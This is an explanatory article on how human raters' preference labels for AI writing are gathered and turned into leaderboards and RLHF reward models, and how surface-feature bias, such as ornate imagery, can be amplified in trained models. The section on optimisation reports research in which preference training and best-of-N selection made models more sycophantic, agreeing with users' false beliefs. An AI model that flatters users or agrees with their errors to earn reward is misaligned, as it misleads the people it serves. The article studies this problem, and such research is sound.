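# Rater shortcuts and surface-feature bias in human judgements of AI writing

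## How preferences between pieces of AI writing are collected and used

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. Much of this text, such as a short story or a letter of condolence, can't be marked right or wrong the way a sum can, so the companies that build these models ask people to judge it. A person reads two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to rank models and train new ones.

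A rater is anyone who judges which of two AI outputs is better, whether for a wage, for a research study or out of curiosity. Each such judgement is a pairwise comparison, and its recorded result is a preference label. Raters can see a story's length, layout and more colourful phrases within seconds, but they have to read it through to judge its plot and whether it makes sense. If they rely on what they can see at once, the rankings and models based on their labels will favour the same features.

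### The path of one label

Few developers publish how they collect their labels. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes collection as one of the most opaque parts of the process. One exception is the chip maker NVIDIA, where Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) documented and released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons.

Each comparison starts with a prompt from a public log of real chatbot conversations. The prompt might ask for an engaging story, which Wang and colleagues give as an example of a task whose results are hard to verify. Two different models each write a response. Three to five raters independently read both and choose on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. They can also mark both responses as invalid. Each rater gives a reason in one or two sentences.

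NVIDIA's team then cleans the ratings. Suppose five raters answer −2, −1, −1, +1 and +3. The team keeps the three answers that lie closest together (−2, −1 and −1), averages them to −1.33 and rounds to −1, which means "response 1 is slightly better". The two ratings that favoured response 2 do not affect the label. If the three closest answers span more than two points, the team discards the comparison, on the view that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something. The team also does not train on comparisons whose average rounds to 0. In an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 22% of comparisons ended at 0 because raters disagreed.

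This procedure removes careless answers, but it also removes honest minority tastes, which look the same from the outside. It does not correct for a habit that all five raters share.

The winning text goes into the data as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Lambert points out that "chosen" often means only better than the one alternative on the screen, rather than correct, and both texts may be poor.

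### From labels to a ranking

The best-known public ranking built on such choices comes from Arena, a website formerly named Chatbot Arena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns which models wrote them. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the official ranking, according to its *FAQ*. Arena shares some of the feedback with model developers, so a single vote can serve both purposes.

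To turn votes into scores, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every competitor one score and derives the chance of a win from the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A is ahead by 0.5, then exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, and 1/1.61 is about 0.62, so A wins roughly 62 comparisons in 100. A gap of 1 gives 73 wins and a gap of 2 gives 88. The win rate depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

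In practice the votes are known and the scores are not, so a computer searches for the scores that make the votes most probable. The scores also allow a comparison between models that were never paired in a vote. If A leads C by 0.5 and C leads B by 0.5, the formula puts A ahead of B by 1. Arena had earlier used Elo, the rating system from chess. When the site switched, LMSYS, the research group then running it, noted in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that standard Elo assumes a player's strength changes over time.

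Statistical studies often report the same information as odds. Winning 62 times in 100 means odds of 62 to 38, or about 1.63 to 1. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. If a model's stories win half their comparisons without headings (odds of 1) and 60% with headings (odds of 1.5), the odds ratio for headings is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean headings make no difference.

The gaps at the top of a real ranking are small. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 425 models under creative writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,521, and the fifteenth model had 1,482. On the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the leader would beat the runner-up in about 50.6% of votes and the fifteenth model in about 56%. A stylistic feature that wins a model six more votes in every hundred can therefore close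 the gap between fifteenth place and first. Arena can extend the formula to hold features such as length and formatting equal, a method called style control.

### From labels to a trained model

Preference training makes a language model more likely to produce outputs that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert outlines three steps: training a model to follow instructions, collecting preference labels and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against the reward model.

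A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a given prompt and response. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that the scores now belong to individual texts. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's actual choice. If the model scores the chosen story 0.5 above the rejected one, that probability is 0.62 and the penalty is 0.47. If it scores the chosen story 0.5 below the rejected one, the penalty is 0.97. Training lowers the average penalty, which raises the scores of chosen texts and lowers those of rejected texts.

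Once the reward model is trained, the process can continue without raters. The language model generates text, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce text that scores higher. A penalty usually keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting point.

A standard reward model of this kind receives the two texts and the label, but not the rater's reasons for choosing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, therefore describe a preference label as "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality. Their hypothesis that stress during the work shifts what raters prefer is so far untested, but the statistical point behind it applies to any influence on raters. Collecting more labels tends to cancel out random errors, but not errors that lean the same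 way.

Language models now do part of the judging much more cheaply than people, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still guard their human labels as a competitive advantage. He says a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks.

### Three groups of raters

Contract workers supply most of the labels that companies train on. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on NVIDIA's dataset. Contract workers get training, written instructions and often a deadline.

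Raters are sometimes instructed to reward features that are visible at a glance, so a preference for neatly laid-out answers may reflect the instructions rather than bias. Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published, raters should prioritise overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. Length should in most cases have no direct effect on the choice, though raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses. But they should generally prefer a response that paragraphs, lists or tables make more readable, and a major difference in readability and formatting justifies the verdict "much better".

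Crowdworkers take part in academic studies through online marketplaces, usually for a small payment per task. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records from one such marketplace, Prolific. Studies like this are far smaller than a company's dataset, but the researchers control exactly what each person sees, so they can change one property of a text and see how this affects people's judgements.

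Users who vote on Arena are unpaid, write their own prompts and follow no guidelines. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes. Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements. Voters know what their prompts are for, while contract workers have to guess. But voters can vote without reading the responses to the end.

### Three ways to ask

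In a pairwise choice, raters pick the better of two texts, and sometimes they can also say how strongly they prefer it or declare a tie. Chiang and colleagues chose this format because a crowd of strangers will not share one grading standard. In a numerical rating, raters give each text a score, typically from 1 to 5. In the remaining format, they score each text separately on several qualities, such as factual errors, repetition and relevance.

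Ratings depend on the rater's standards, which can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) showed this with 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that period. Arena voters can choose A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The last option judges the answers against the voter's own standard instead of against each other. Its share of votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and in fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time. Yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat throughout 2024. This is a good argument for pairwise choices if the aim is a ranking, because voters' standards rose without changing which model they thought was better.

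Scoring qualities separately can provide more information, but raters find it hard to judge each quality independently. Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them down for factual errors, even though a statement's accuracy doesn't depend on the prompt. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected all the other ratings.

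Developers train most reward models on choices between responses. Even when raters say how strongly they prefer one response, developers often keep only which one they preferred, though the reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* used both choices and numerical ratings.

### Agreement and accuracy

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. If ten raters always pick the longer of two stories, their labels are perfectly reliable, because the raters agree with each other and would make the same choices a week later. But the labels have very little validity as a measure of which story is better.

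The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who choose between A and B by tossing coins will match about half the time. If two real raters match on 75% of comparisons, they are halfway between chance (50%) and perfect agreement (100%), so kappa is 0.5. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for their dataset, using a version of kappa that counts a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" more heavily than one between neighbouring points on the scale. That is very high for judgements of open-ended writing, partly because they measured it after removing outlying answers and the comparisons with large disagreements.

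Raters also agree less when a judgement takes more work. Hosking and colleagues, using a related statistic, found agreement of 0.94 on whether a response refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors, which requires checking.

### Three explanations of one choice

A surface feature is a property of a text that a reader can notice without following or checking the content, such as length, bold type, a confident tone or a striking image in the opening line. A rater takes a shortcut by judging such a feature instead of the quality in question, for instance by scrolling through two stories and picking the longer one. The result is surface-feature bias, a systematic effect of these features on judgements beyond what they contribute to quality.

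Suppose raters compare two short stories about a lighthouse keeper, one full of striking images and the other plain, and 62% choose the striking one. Three quite different explanations could account for this preference.

Perhaps the raters took a shortcut and judged the writing good because it had images, when a careful reading would have changed some of their minds. In that case, the label is wrong by the raters' own standards.

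The raters may have read both stories carefully and chosen the ornate one because they like ornate prose. A critic who dislikes such prose has different taste, but that doesn't make the raters' choice a mistake. The label is right for these raters and becomes a problem only when a developer treats it as right for everybody.

The striking story may also win because it really is better, if the model that produces more vivid images also builds better plots. The images are then a fair clue to something raters would have found anyway. The model's skill is a confounder, a factor that affects both the feature under study and the verdict, and so links the two even if neither causes the other. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step. The explanation may make the answer both longer and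 better, so longer answers would win more votes even if no voter cared about length.

Hosking and colleagues had the same difficulty with tone. Responses that raters found more assertive also got higher marks for quality, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers could not tell from this whether assertive responses tend to be better or good responses seem assertive.

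The three accounts predict different results. If raters use a feature as a shortcut, their preference for it should weaken when they have more time or a reason to read closely. If they simply like the feature, the preference should remain. If the feature only tends to appear in better writing, adding it to a text without changing anything else should not win more votes. This last test is harder to apply to fiction, because imagery is easy to spot but also affects how good a story is, whereas bold type in a factual answer changes none of the facts. Raters' written reasons, where a dataset includes them, help only partly, because someone who chose at a glance can still write a sensible explanation afterwards.

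## Theories of why a hurried rater would judge by the surface

Four ideas from older psychological research on hasty judgement apply to raters: satisficing, processing fluency, the halo effect and the lens model. Any of them could explain why a rater picks the striking lighthouse story over a better one, but they lead to different predictions about whether the same rater would choose differently with another ten minutes.

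### Satisficing

To answer a survey question well, respondents have to recall what they know, weigh it and fit the result to the options on offer. This takes work, and some settle for an answer that is good enough to get them to the next question, which survey researchers call satisficing. Mild satisficers recall a little and stop, while extreme ones skip recalling and weighing altogether and choose an option that looks reasonable.

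Comparing two 1,000-word stories is harder than answering most survey questions. Reading both takes about eight minutes at an ordinary pace, and raters then have to remember how coherent the first one was while they judge the second. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* covers the nearest equivalent in survey research, a question with two possible answers. It uses a theory in which satisficing depends on respondents' ability, their motivation and the difficulty of the question. Raters should therefore take fewer shortcuts when the texts are short, when they care about the result, or when they read well enough to compare the texts easily. More time should help only raters who want to use it, so a looser deadline may change nothing if they earn a fixed sum per comparison.

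Satisficing theory most directly predicts choices based on an option's position. People who read a list of options tend to take the first acceptable one, and people who hear the list tend to take the last, which is still fresh in their minds. A rater with such a habit might favour whichever story is on the left, and a developer can cancel this out by shuffling the order. The theory predicts a surface-feature bias, such as a preference for vivid prose, only if we also assume that raters who stop early still look at the texts and go by whatever they notice. Hosking and colleagues make this assumption when they write that annotators look for shortcuts, and so rely more on fluency and complex language than on facts they would have to check.

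The study's results only partly fit satisficing. In its estimates, refusing the request lowered a response's overall mark more than any other error, and far more than factual errors did. A satisficer would mark this way, but so would an attentive rater who finds a refusal useless and a small factual slip tolerable. The raters were also paying at least some attention. When one of the two responses on screen answered a different prompt, they gave it the lower mark more than 97% of the time.

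Consistent answers don't rule out satisficing. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, an experiment with university students and paid online respondents, addresses the danger that quick answers make data look more reliable and valid than they are.

### Processing fluency

When a text is easy to read, people tend to treat that ease as evidence about the text. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises the research as finding that ease of reading shapes impressions of a message's quality independently of its substance. Even raters who read every word can think an argument is sound because it is easy to read.

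Alter et al. tested what happens when a task feels harder. In four experiments, participants read material in a degraded font or awkward lettering, or furrowed their brows while they worked. They then relied less on rules of thumb and on superficial cues in persuasive messages, and they did better on logic problems. The researchers concluded that difficulty prompts more careful reasoning. If so, raters would favour a polished text both because it feels good to read and because nothing in it prompts them to check it. They would examine a clumsier text more closely and find its mistakes. However, later attempts to improve people's reasoning with hard-to-read fonts have mostly failed, so this explanation is less certain than the basic link between ease and liking.

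Fluency accounts well for a preference for short paragraphs and clear headings, but poorly for a preference for dense imagery, which often makes prose harder to read. If raters favour ornate stories, there is probably another reason, perhaps that unusual images attract attention.

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described how an overall impression of a person affects the ratings of that person's separate abilities. In the standard account, given in the early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, judges who like someone rate him high on every good quality, which produces high correlations between abilities that have little to do with each other. Similarly, an elegant opening could raise a story's marks for plot and character before the rater has reached either.

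In 1907, Frederic Wells had noticed the same tendency in judgements of writing. His *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* used 20 sets of rankings, mostly from graduate students of English at Columbia University. The raters ranked ten American authors, from Bryant to Thoreau, for general merit and then for ten separate qualities such as charm, clearness, force and imagination. Wells observed that people tended to grade general merit again when they were supposed to be grading a quality, especially if the quality was vague.

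Wells's graders produced overall rankings that followed euphony (how pleasant the prose sounds) and finish much more closely than clearness. They also agreed most on euphony and finish. Wells thought they gave both qualities too much weight, but he had no independent measure of merit to show this, and the graders worked from memory, with no texts in front of them. Still, they evidently relied on polish despite their literary training.

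A writer who takes care over sentences may also take care over plot, so high correlations between ratings don't prove a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues found better evidence by slipping in mismatched responses, which raters also marked down for factual errors. They expect precise instructions, worked examples and a trained group of raters to reduce the problem but not remove it.

### The lens model

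In the lens model, which goes back to the psychologists Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik, a judge infers a hidden quality from visible cues. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes two links for each cue. The strength of its link to the hidden quality is the cue's ecological validity, and the strength of its link to the judgement shows how much the judge relies on it. Accuracy depends largely on how well the judge's reliance on the cues matches their validity.

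Their main example is Kenneth Hammond's 1955 study, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots. Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, so the cues carried some information, but the judgements were far from accurate.

An equation from this tradition shows where accuracy gets lost. If judges simply add up weighted cues, and what the cues leave unexplained is noise, then

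accuracy = (how well the cues can predict quality) × (how closely the judge's weights match the best ones) × (how consistently the judge applies them)

Each term is a correlation. If the cues could predict a story's quality at 0.7, a careful rater with 0.8 for matching and 0.9 for consistency would have an accuracy of about 0.50. A hurried rater who goes by length alone might be more reliable, with a perfect 1.0 for consistency, but much less valid, since a matching score of only 0.4 would lower accuracy to 0.28.

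Using a surface cue is therefore a mistake only when the rater trusts it more than its accuracy warrants. With human authors, polished sentences have probably been a fair sign of a polished plot, because both take effort. A language model can polish every sentence with no extra effort, whether or not the plot makes sense. Raters who judge its text as they would a human's would then overrate it, even if they worked honestly. They could learn how much to trust each cue if they found out when they were wrong, but preference tasks rarely have known correct answers.

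Chen and colleagues applied the lens model to 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people. Length, formatting and refusal language were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures designed to capture the qualities people had been asked about, such as creativity and factuality. People who said they valued a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on the matching text measure. This could be because people judge by impressions, or because the text measures were poor.

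The same data suggest that some participants simply preferred shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more.

### Where the predictions differ

| Account | More time | More reason to care | Training in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Less bias, if raters use the time | Less bias | Less bias, because close reading takes less effort |
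| Processing fluency | Little change unless something prompts a second look | Little change unless raters start checking | Uncertain, since practised readers find more texts easy |
| Halo effect | Little change once the first impression has formed | Some improvement if raters judge each quality afresh | Less bias on clearly defined qualities |
| Lens model | Less bias if reading on reveals better cues | Less bias if raters look for better cues | Less bias if the training covered this kind of text |

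These predictions make it harder to interpret a test that gives raters more time. If raters still prefer a feature, they may have a stable taste for it, or they may be influenced by fluency or a halo effect, which extra time doesn't reliably remove. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change the text itself, for instance by moving a striking image from the first paragraph to the last. A halo from the opening should then weaken, while a taste for striking images should remain.

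### A surface bonus in the Bradley-Terry model

Whatever its psychological cause, a bias has the same effect on the arithmetic. Suppose a and b are the true qualities of texts A and B, and B has a surface advantage worth a bonus s in raters' eyes. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a + s)))

If text B is worse than text A by 0.5, it should win 38% of comparisons when there is no bonus for surface features. If B gets a bonus of 0.8, the gap becomes −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and raters prefer B in 57% of comparisons even though it is the worse text.

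Hiring more raters would not fix this. With 1,000 raters who each vote once, the standard error of B's win rate (the typical size of the random error) is the square root of 0.57 × 0.43 / 1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. The true win rate among such raters almost certainly lies between 54% and 61%, so a developer could be very confident of the wrong answer. A panel of 100 would get the right answer by luck, giving A the majority, about one time in twenty, while a panel of 1,000 would do so about once in a million.

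Reducing the bias works much better. Halving the bonus to 0.4 makes the gap −0.1, so B wins 47.5% of the time and A correctly comes out ahead. The raters are still biased, since B should win only 38% of the time, but adding more of them now makes the correct ranking more certain.

The winner changes only if the bonus for surface features is larger than the difference in quality, so bias matters most in close contests, such as the one at the top of Arena's creative writing leaderboard.

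The example assumes that quality and surface are separate amounts that add up, which is reasonable for bold type but doubtful for imagery. It also assumes that the bonus has the same sign for most raters. If half of them gave ornate prose a bonus of 0.8 and the other half subtracted 0.8, B would win about 39% of the time, close to the 38% it would win on quality alone.

Its most important assumption is that the 0.8 isn't part of quality. Raters who really preferred ornate prose would produce the same 57%, so the votes alone aren't enough to distinguish that preference from a shortcut.

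### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Wells used an example to explain the difference between random and shared errors. When a group of people sort weights that are nearly equal, their mistakes point in different directions, so the average order comes close to the correct one. If some of the weights are heated and others cooled, the cold ones feel heavier, so everyone errs in the same direction and the average order is wrong. A person who gets all the weights at the same temperature may sort them correctly and yet differ most from the group.

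If only one rater reads to the end and disagrees with the rest, quality checks based on agreement would treat that rater as careless. NVIDIA's procedure of keeping the three closest ratings out of five could discard that rater's score.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate two problems that are easy to run together. A systematic lean moves the average, and it does so even if every rater works alone and has never heard of the others. Correlation is a different matter. If raters share a vendor, a training session or a schedule, their errors may rise and fall together, so that 1,000 votes hold less information than 1,000 independent ones. The usual correction divides the number of raters by

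1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the size of each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation within it. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, and 1,000 raters are worth about 48. In the example above, the standard error would grow from 1.6 points to about 7. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

Correlated votes make a developer overconfident, and more independent groups of raters would cure that. A lean that all the groups share would remain.

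### A hypothesis about raters under strain

Raters can share a bias without taking shortcuts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an untested hypothesis that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and stay with the emotion for a long time before suggesting anything practical. Such raters might read every word, but their psychological state would have shifted their judgement.

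The strain might come from shifts spent labelling violent or abusive material for safety systems, with the effects carrying over into preference work. Or it might come from the preference work, if that includes prompts about self-harm, abuse and crisis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and that little is known about conditions in preference ranking.

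Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for unconditional validation should grow with their exposure to distressing content, but only someone with a company's internal records could check this. Outsiders could test another on public models: the emotional style should be strongest in answers about trauma or loneliness and close to normal in answers to neutral questions. If companies had trained for friendliness in general, warmth should rise everywhere. However, this test would not rule out that a company deliberately made its model warmer in just those conversations, which is one of the alternative explanations they list.

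Their arithmetic is useful whether or not the hypothesis is true. If 20% of labels come from raters in a shifted state, and the shift makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response, that kind of response's overall share rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. A pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47. A reward model that fits this split exactly gives the favoured response 0.12 more reward. The same calculation applies if the 20% are satisficers who favour headings.

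### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Preference training can turn an extra 0.12 of reward into a large change in what a model writes. Under ideal training, the new probability of each text is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the total is 1. Here r is the reward and λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If one text has 0.12 more reward than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(0.12/λ).

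Suppose a model writes ornate and plain stories equally often, and the two kinds differ in reward only by this 0.12. With the penalty weight λ at 1, training raises the share of ornate stories to 53%, which matches the raters' preference. With λ at 0.1, the odds of an ornate story rise by a factor of 3.3 and the share reaches 77%. With λ at 0.05, it reaches 92%. The raters' preference is equally slight in all three cases, but the model gets more reward by writing ornate stories more often, and a weaker penalty limits that shift less.

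Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any feature that one can score in a text:

change in the feature's rate = Cov(feature, exp(r/λ)) / average of exp(r/λ)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together. Both the covariance and the average are calculated over texts from the model before training. For the ornate stories with λ at 0.1, the exponential is 3.32 for ornate texts and 1 for plain ones. Dividing the covariance of 0.58 by the average of 2.16 gives a rise of 0.27, which takes the rate from 50% to 77% as before.

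The formula requires only that the feature and the reward be correlated, for whatever reason. If ornate stories earn more reward because the model gives them better plots, training will make the model's prose more ornate even though no rater cared about the prose. So a rise in a surface feature after training is not enough to show that the raters were biased.

When training is gentle, a feature spreads if texts with it earn more reward on average than texts without it, and becomes rarer if they earn less. Under strong optimisation, rare texts with very high scores can reverse this. Suppose plain stories all score 0, while 95% of ornate ones score −0.1 and the other 5% score 1, so ornate stories average −0.045. With λ at 1, training makes ornate stories very slightly rarer, but with λ at 0.2 it raises their share from half to 89%, because the model moves towards the few that score 1.

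Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the raters. They take every pairing of a text that has the feature with one that lacks it, convert the first text's win rate to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and average the results. If the reward model can match the raters' preferences exactly, the gap in average reward has the same sign as this number.

A feature can win a majority of votes and still have negative average log-odds. If ornate stories win 60% of the votes in nine pairings and 1% in a tenth, they take 54% of the votes overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative because the one story that nearly everyone rejects outweighs the nine that people mildly prefer.

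Another way to use a reward model is to generate several texts and keep the one with the highest score, which is known as best-of-N. Only the ranking matters, so if four stories are otherwise equal and ornate ones get any bonus, an ornate story will win unless all four are plain. If the model writes ornate stories half the time, one will win about 94% of the time. In practice, stories differ in many other ways that affect the score, which weakens the effect.

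Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing responses did on roughly 30–40%. Best-of-N selection then made the model more sycophantic on those 30–40% and less so on the others, as the theory predicted. This supports the part of the theory that links reward to behaviour, but it is not evidence about imagery or layout.

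The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them and training that reaches the exact optimum, none of which real developers have. A reward model trained on limited data may miss a subtle bias. It may also exaggerate a crude one, such as a preference for length or headings, because these are easier to learn than the quality of a plot. How much training changes a model also depends on how the model wrote beforehand. If it already writes ornate stories 99% of the time, training has little room to add more.

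Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts just enough reward from texts with the unwanted feature to stop it from spreading. The developer needs a program that reliably detects the feature during training. A program can easily count words, but it would need much the same judgement that the raters were hired to supply to tell a good image from a merely striking one.

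## Critics' close readings of AI fiction

Early in 2025, several critics began to argue that AI fiction impresses readers only until they read it closely. They were reacting to fiction by two models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-R1 in January, mainly for mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, but people who tried it on fiction found its prose surprisingly literary. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a story by an unreleased OpenAI model.

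### R1's fiction and the Altman story

In *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* (2025), Justis Mills, who had taught flash fiction (stories of a page or two) and run a magazine of it, describes asking R1 for a story good enough for *SmokeLong*, a leading magazine in the genre. In the story, a woman finds her shadow under the kitchen table, coiled "like a serpent made of smoke". Mills would have been happy enough to see this in an undergraduate workshop but thought the story had nothing beneath its surface. Mills considers its theme, grief, the most basic in flash fiction, and a shadow the most basic image for grief.

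Some of R1's details also make no sense. In another of its stories, a couple collect sounds in jars, including "the wet sigh of a hospital ventilator". Mills objects that they could hardly have collected that sound together if one of them was dying on the ventilator. Mills calls the detail an emotional cheap shot that works only on a reader who isn't paying attention.

Altman posted the OpenAI story on 11 March. According to the Daily Dot (2025), it was 1,184 words long and answered a request for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own invention. The narrator, an AI, describes a woman named Mila who talks to it to hear her dead partner's voice. She visits less often and then stops, and the narrator admits that it made her up. Altman wrote that this was the first time he had been "really struck" by something an AI had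 written. Many readers disagreed, and Mills thought the story had the same faults as R1's, though slightly milder.

### The eyeball kick

The blogger nostalgebraist compared the two models in *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2025). The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and nostalgebraist also borrowed Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick". Scott Alexander, in a May 2026 essay on taste for his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains an eyeball kick as a flashy stylistic move that catches the reader's attention at once. Ginsberg's "hydrogen jukebox" puts together two words that don't belong together, and the reader feels a jolt before working out whether the combination means anything.

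AI fiction most often produces this jolt by combining something abstract or intangible with something the reader can see, touch or taste. Both models also describe objects and ideas as if they were alive, and they repeatedly use a small set of words.

| Habit | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a bodiless thing physical qualities | Laughter pools on the floor "like liquid amber" | Sorrow has a link to "the taste of metal" |
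| Personification | A toaster giggles | Absence and latency "drink tea in empty kitchens" |
| Favoured words | "Shadow", "echo" | "Echo", "hum", "ghosts" |

Coagulopath, a writer who commented on Mills's essay, listed R1's stock images as shadows, echoes, whispers, voids, heartbeats, pulses, rivers and flowers, and guessed that R1 had 20 or 30 of them and picked one at random. Coagulopath also retold the stories in plain language and found that almost nothing remained of their plots. Despite these criticisms, Coagulopath considered R1 the best model for creative writing at the time.

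The habits might have come from the prompt, since asking for something "literary" invites ornate prose. To check, nostalgebraist had R1 write pastiches of famous authors whose styles had little in common. The habits appeared in these too, except in the Hemingway pastiche, where R1 mostly kept to plain sentences. R1 therefore wrote ornately by default but could avoid eyeball kicks when the request ruled them out strongly enough.

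Even the Hemingway story may have had its own recurring pattern. One reader noticed that sentence after sentence ended in a pair of adjectives, as in "He drank coffee at a stall, bitter and thick". The reader checked part of *A Farewell to Arms* and found one such sentence, then none for the next dozen pages.

### Observations and a guess

Two of the critics' observations are fairly solid. The first is that models from unrelated companies had the same habits. The evidence for OpenAI's model was a single story, which Altman had picked, but it is easy to check. The essayist Sam Kriss counted a total of seven uses of "quiet", "hum", "humming", "echo", "liminal" and "ghosts" in it, or about one every 170 words.

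Some of the resemblance comes from the prompt. A writer at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, gave more than a dozen models the same prompt. Many of the stories contained blinking cursors, fingers on keyboards, dim or empty rooms and some kind of humming. A story about an AI is likely to include computers and the sounds they make. But the prompt doesn't explain why R1's stories about shadows and jars, which have no AI in them, use the same kind of figure of speech.

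The effect also wears off. Coagulopath wrote that anyone who had seen about ten R1 samples could recognise the style on sight, and that asking for another version produced more of the same. The first eyeball kick might be a good sentence, but by the twentieth, several stories later, the device is irritating. Raters who make a single pairwise comparison read too little to notice this.

Close reading can show that an image is empty, as with the ventilator, but not who rewarded it. The critics had no information about the raters, so their explanation for these habits was a guess. In nostalgebraist's view, this is the style one would expect if developers had naively optimised their models for human judgements of literary quality. Coagulopath suspected the same, and thought that models were learning to look as if they could write because most people could no longer tell the difference and clicked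 the approving button anyway.

The writer Gwern doubted that the readings were fair to the models, because human authors plan and revise, while Mills had given R1 one short request. Gwern gave another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, several published stories as examples, had it list ideas and choose one, and then had it revise the draft. In the resulting story, something is buried in a garden, and near the end the narrator concludes that the garden "was never forgiving—it was patient". Mills found all the usual faults in it, including grief, burial as a metaphor for grief, and ominous references to hunger. Gwern replied that most of the human examples were also about death, and that Mills was straining to fault lines that would pass without comment in a human's story. Mills couldn't rule out prejudice against AI, but had hated similar lines in many human submissions.

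### Cheap tricks and taste

Alexander turns nostalgebraist's analysis into a general theory of taste. He argues that a model with little capacity and strong pressure to please will learn a few tricks that are easy to produce and work well on untrained readers. His invented example, "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", sounds literary for about half a second, until the reader notices that it is meaningless. A model can produce such lines with only a list of attractive words and a rule for attaching a concrete object to an abstract one.

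By this account, bad taste is the overuse of the easiest tricks, which everyone naturally likes but people who know an art form well get tired of. Good taste avoids these tricks, which leaves room for subtler patterns. Alexander compares AI fiction to a poster for small children, full of rainbows, smiling animals and sparkles. He also discusses an essay by a Kenyan writer whose English teachers drilled pupils to open with a proverb and to have characters stride purposefully instead of walking. Alexander believes that these pupils, under pressure to impress examiners whose own English was limited, developed a style something like a chatbot's.

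The theory combines two complaints that have different consequences for preference labels. One is that some phrases are meaningless, and a rater who likes the granite conundrum only until noticing this has taken a shortcut. The other is overexposure. Alexander says that the "scaffolding" passage in Altman's story, with its "emotions dyed and draped over sentences", basically makes sense and grates only when something like it appears every three sentences. A rater who enjoys it on first reading has made no mistake, but the label causes a problem later, when a developer uses it to train a model that will write for people every day.

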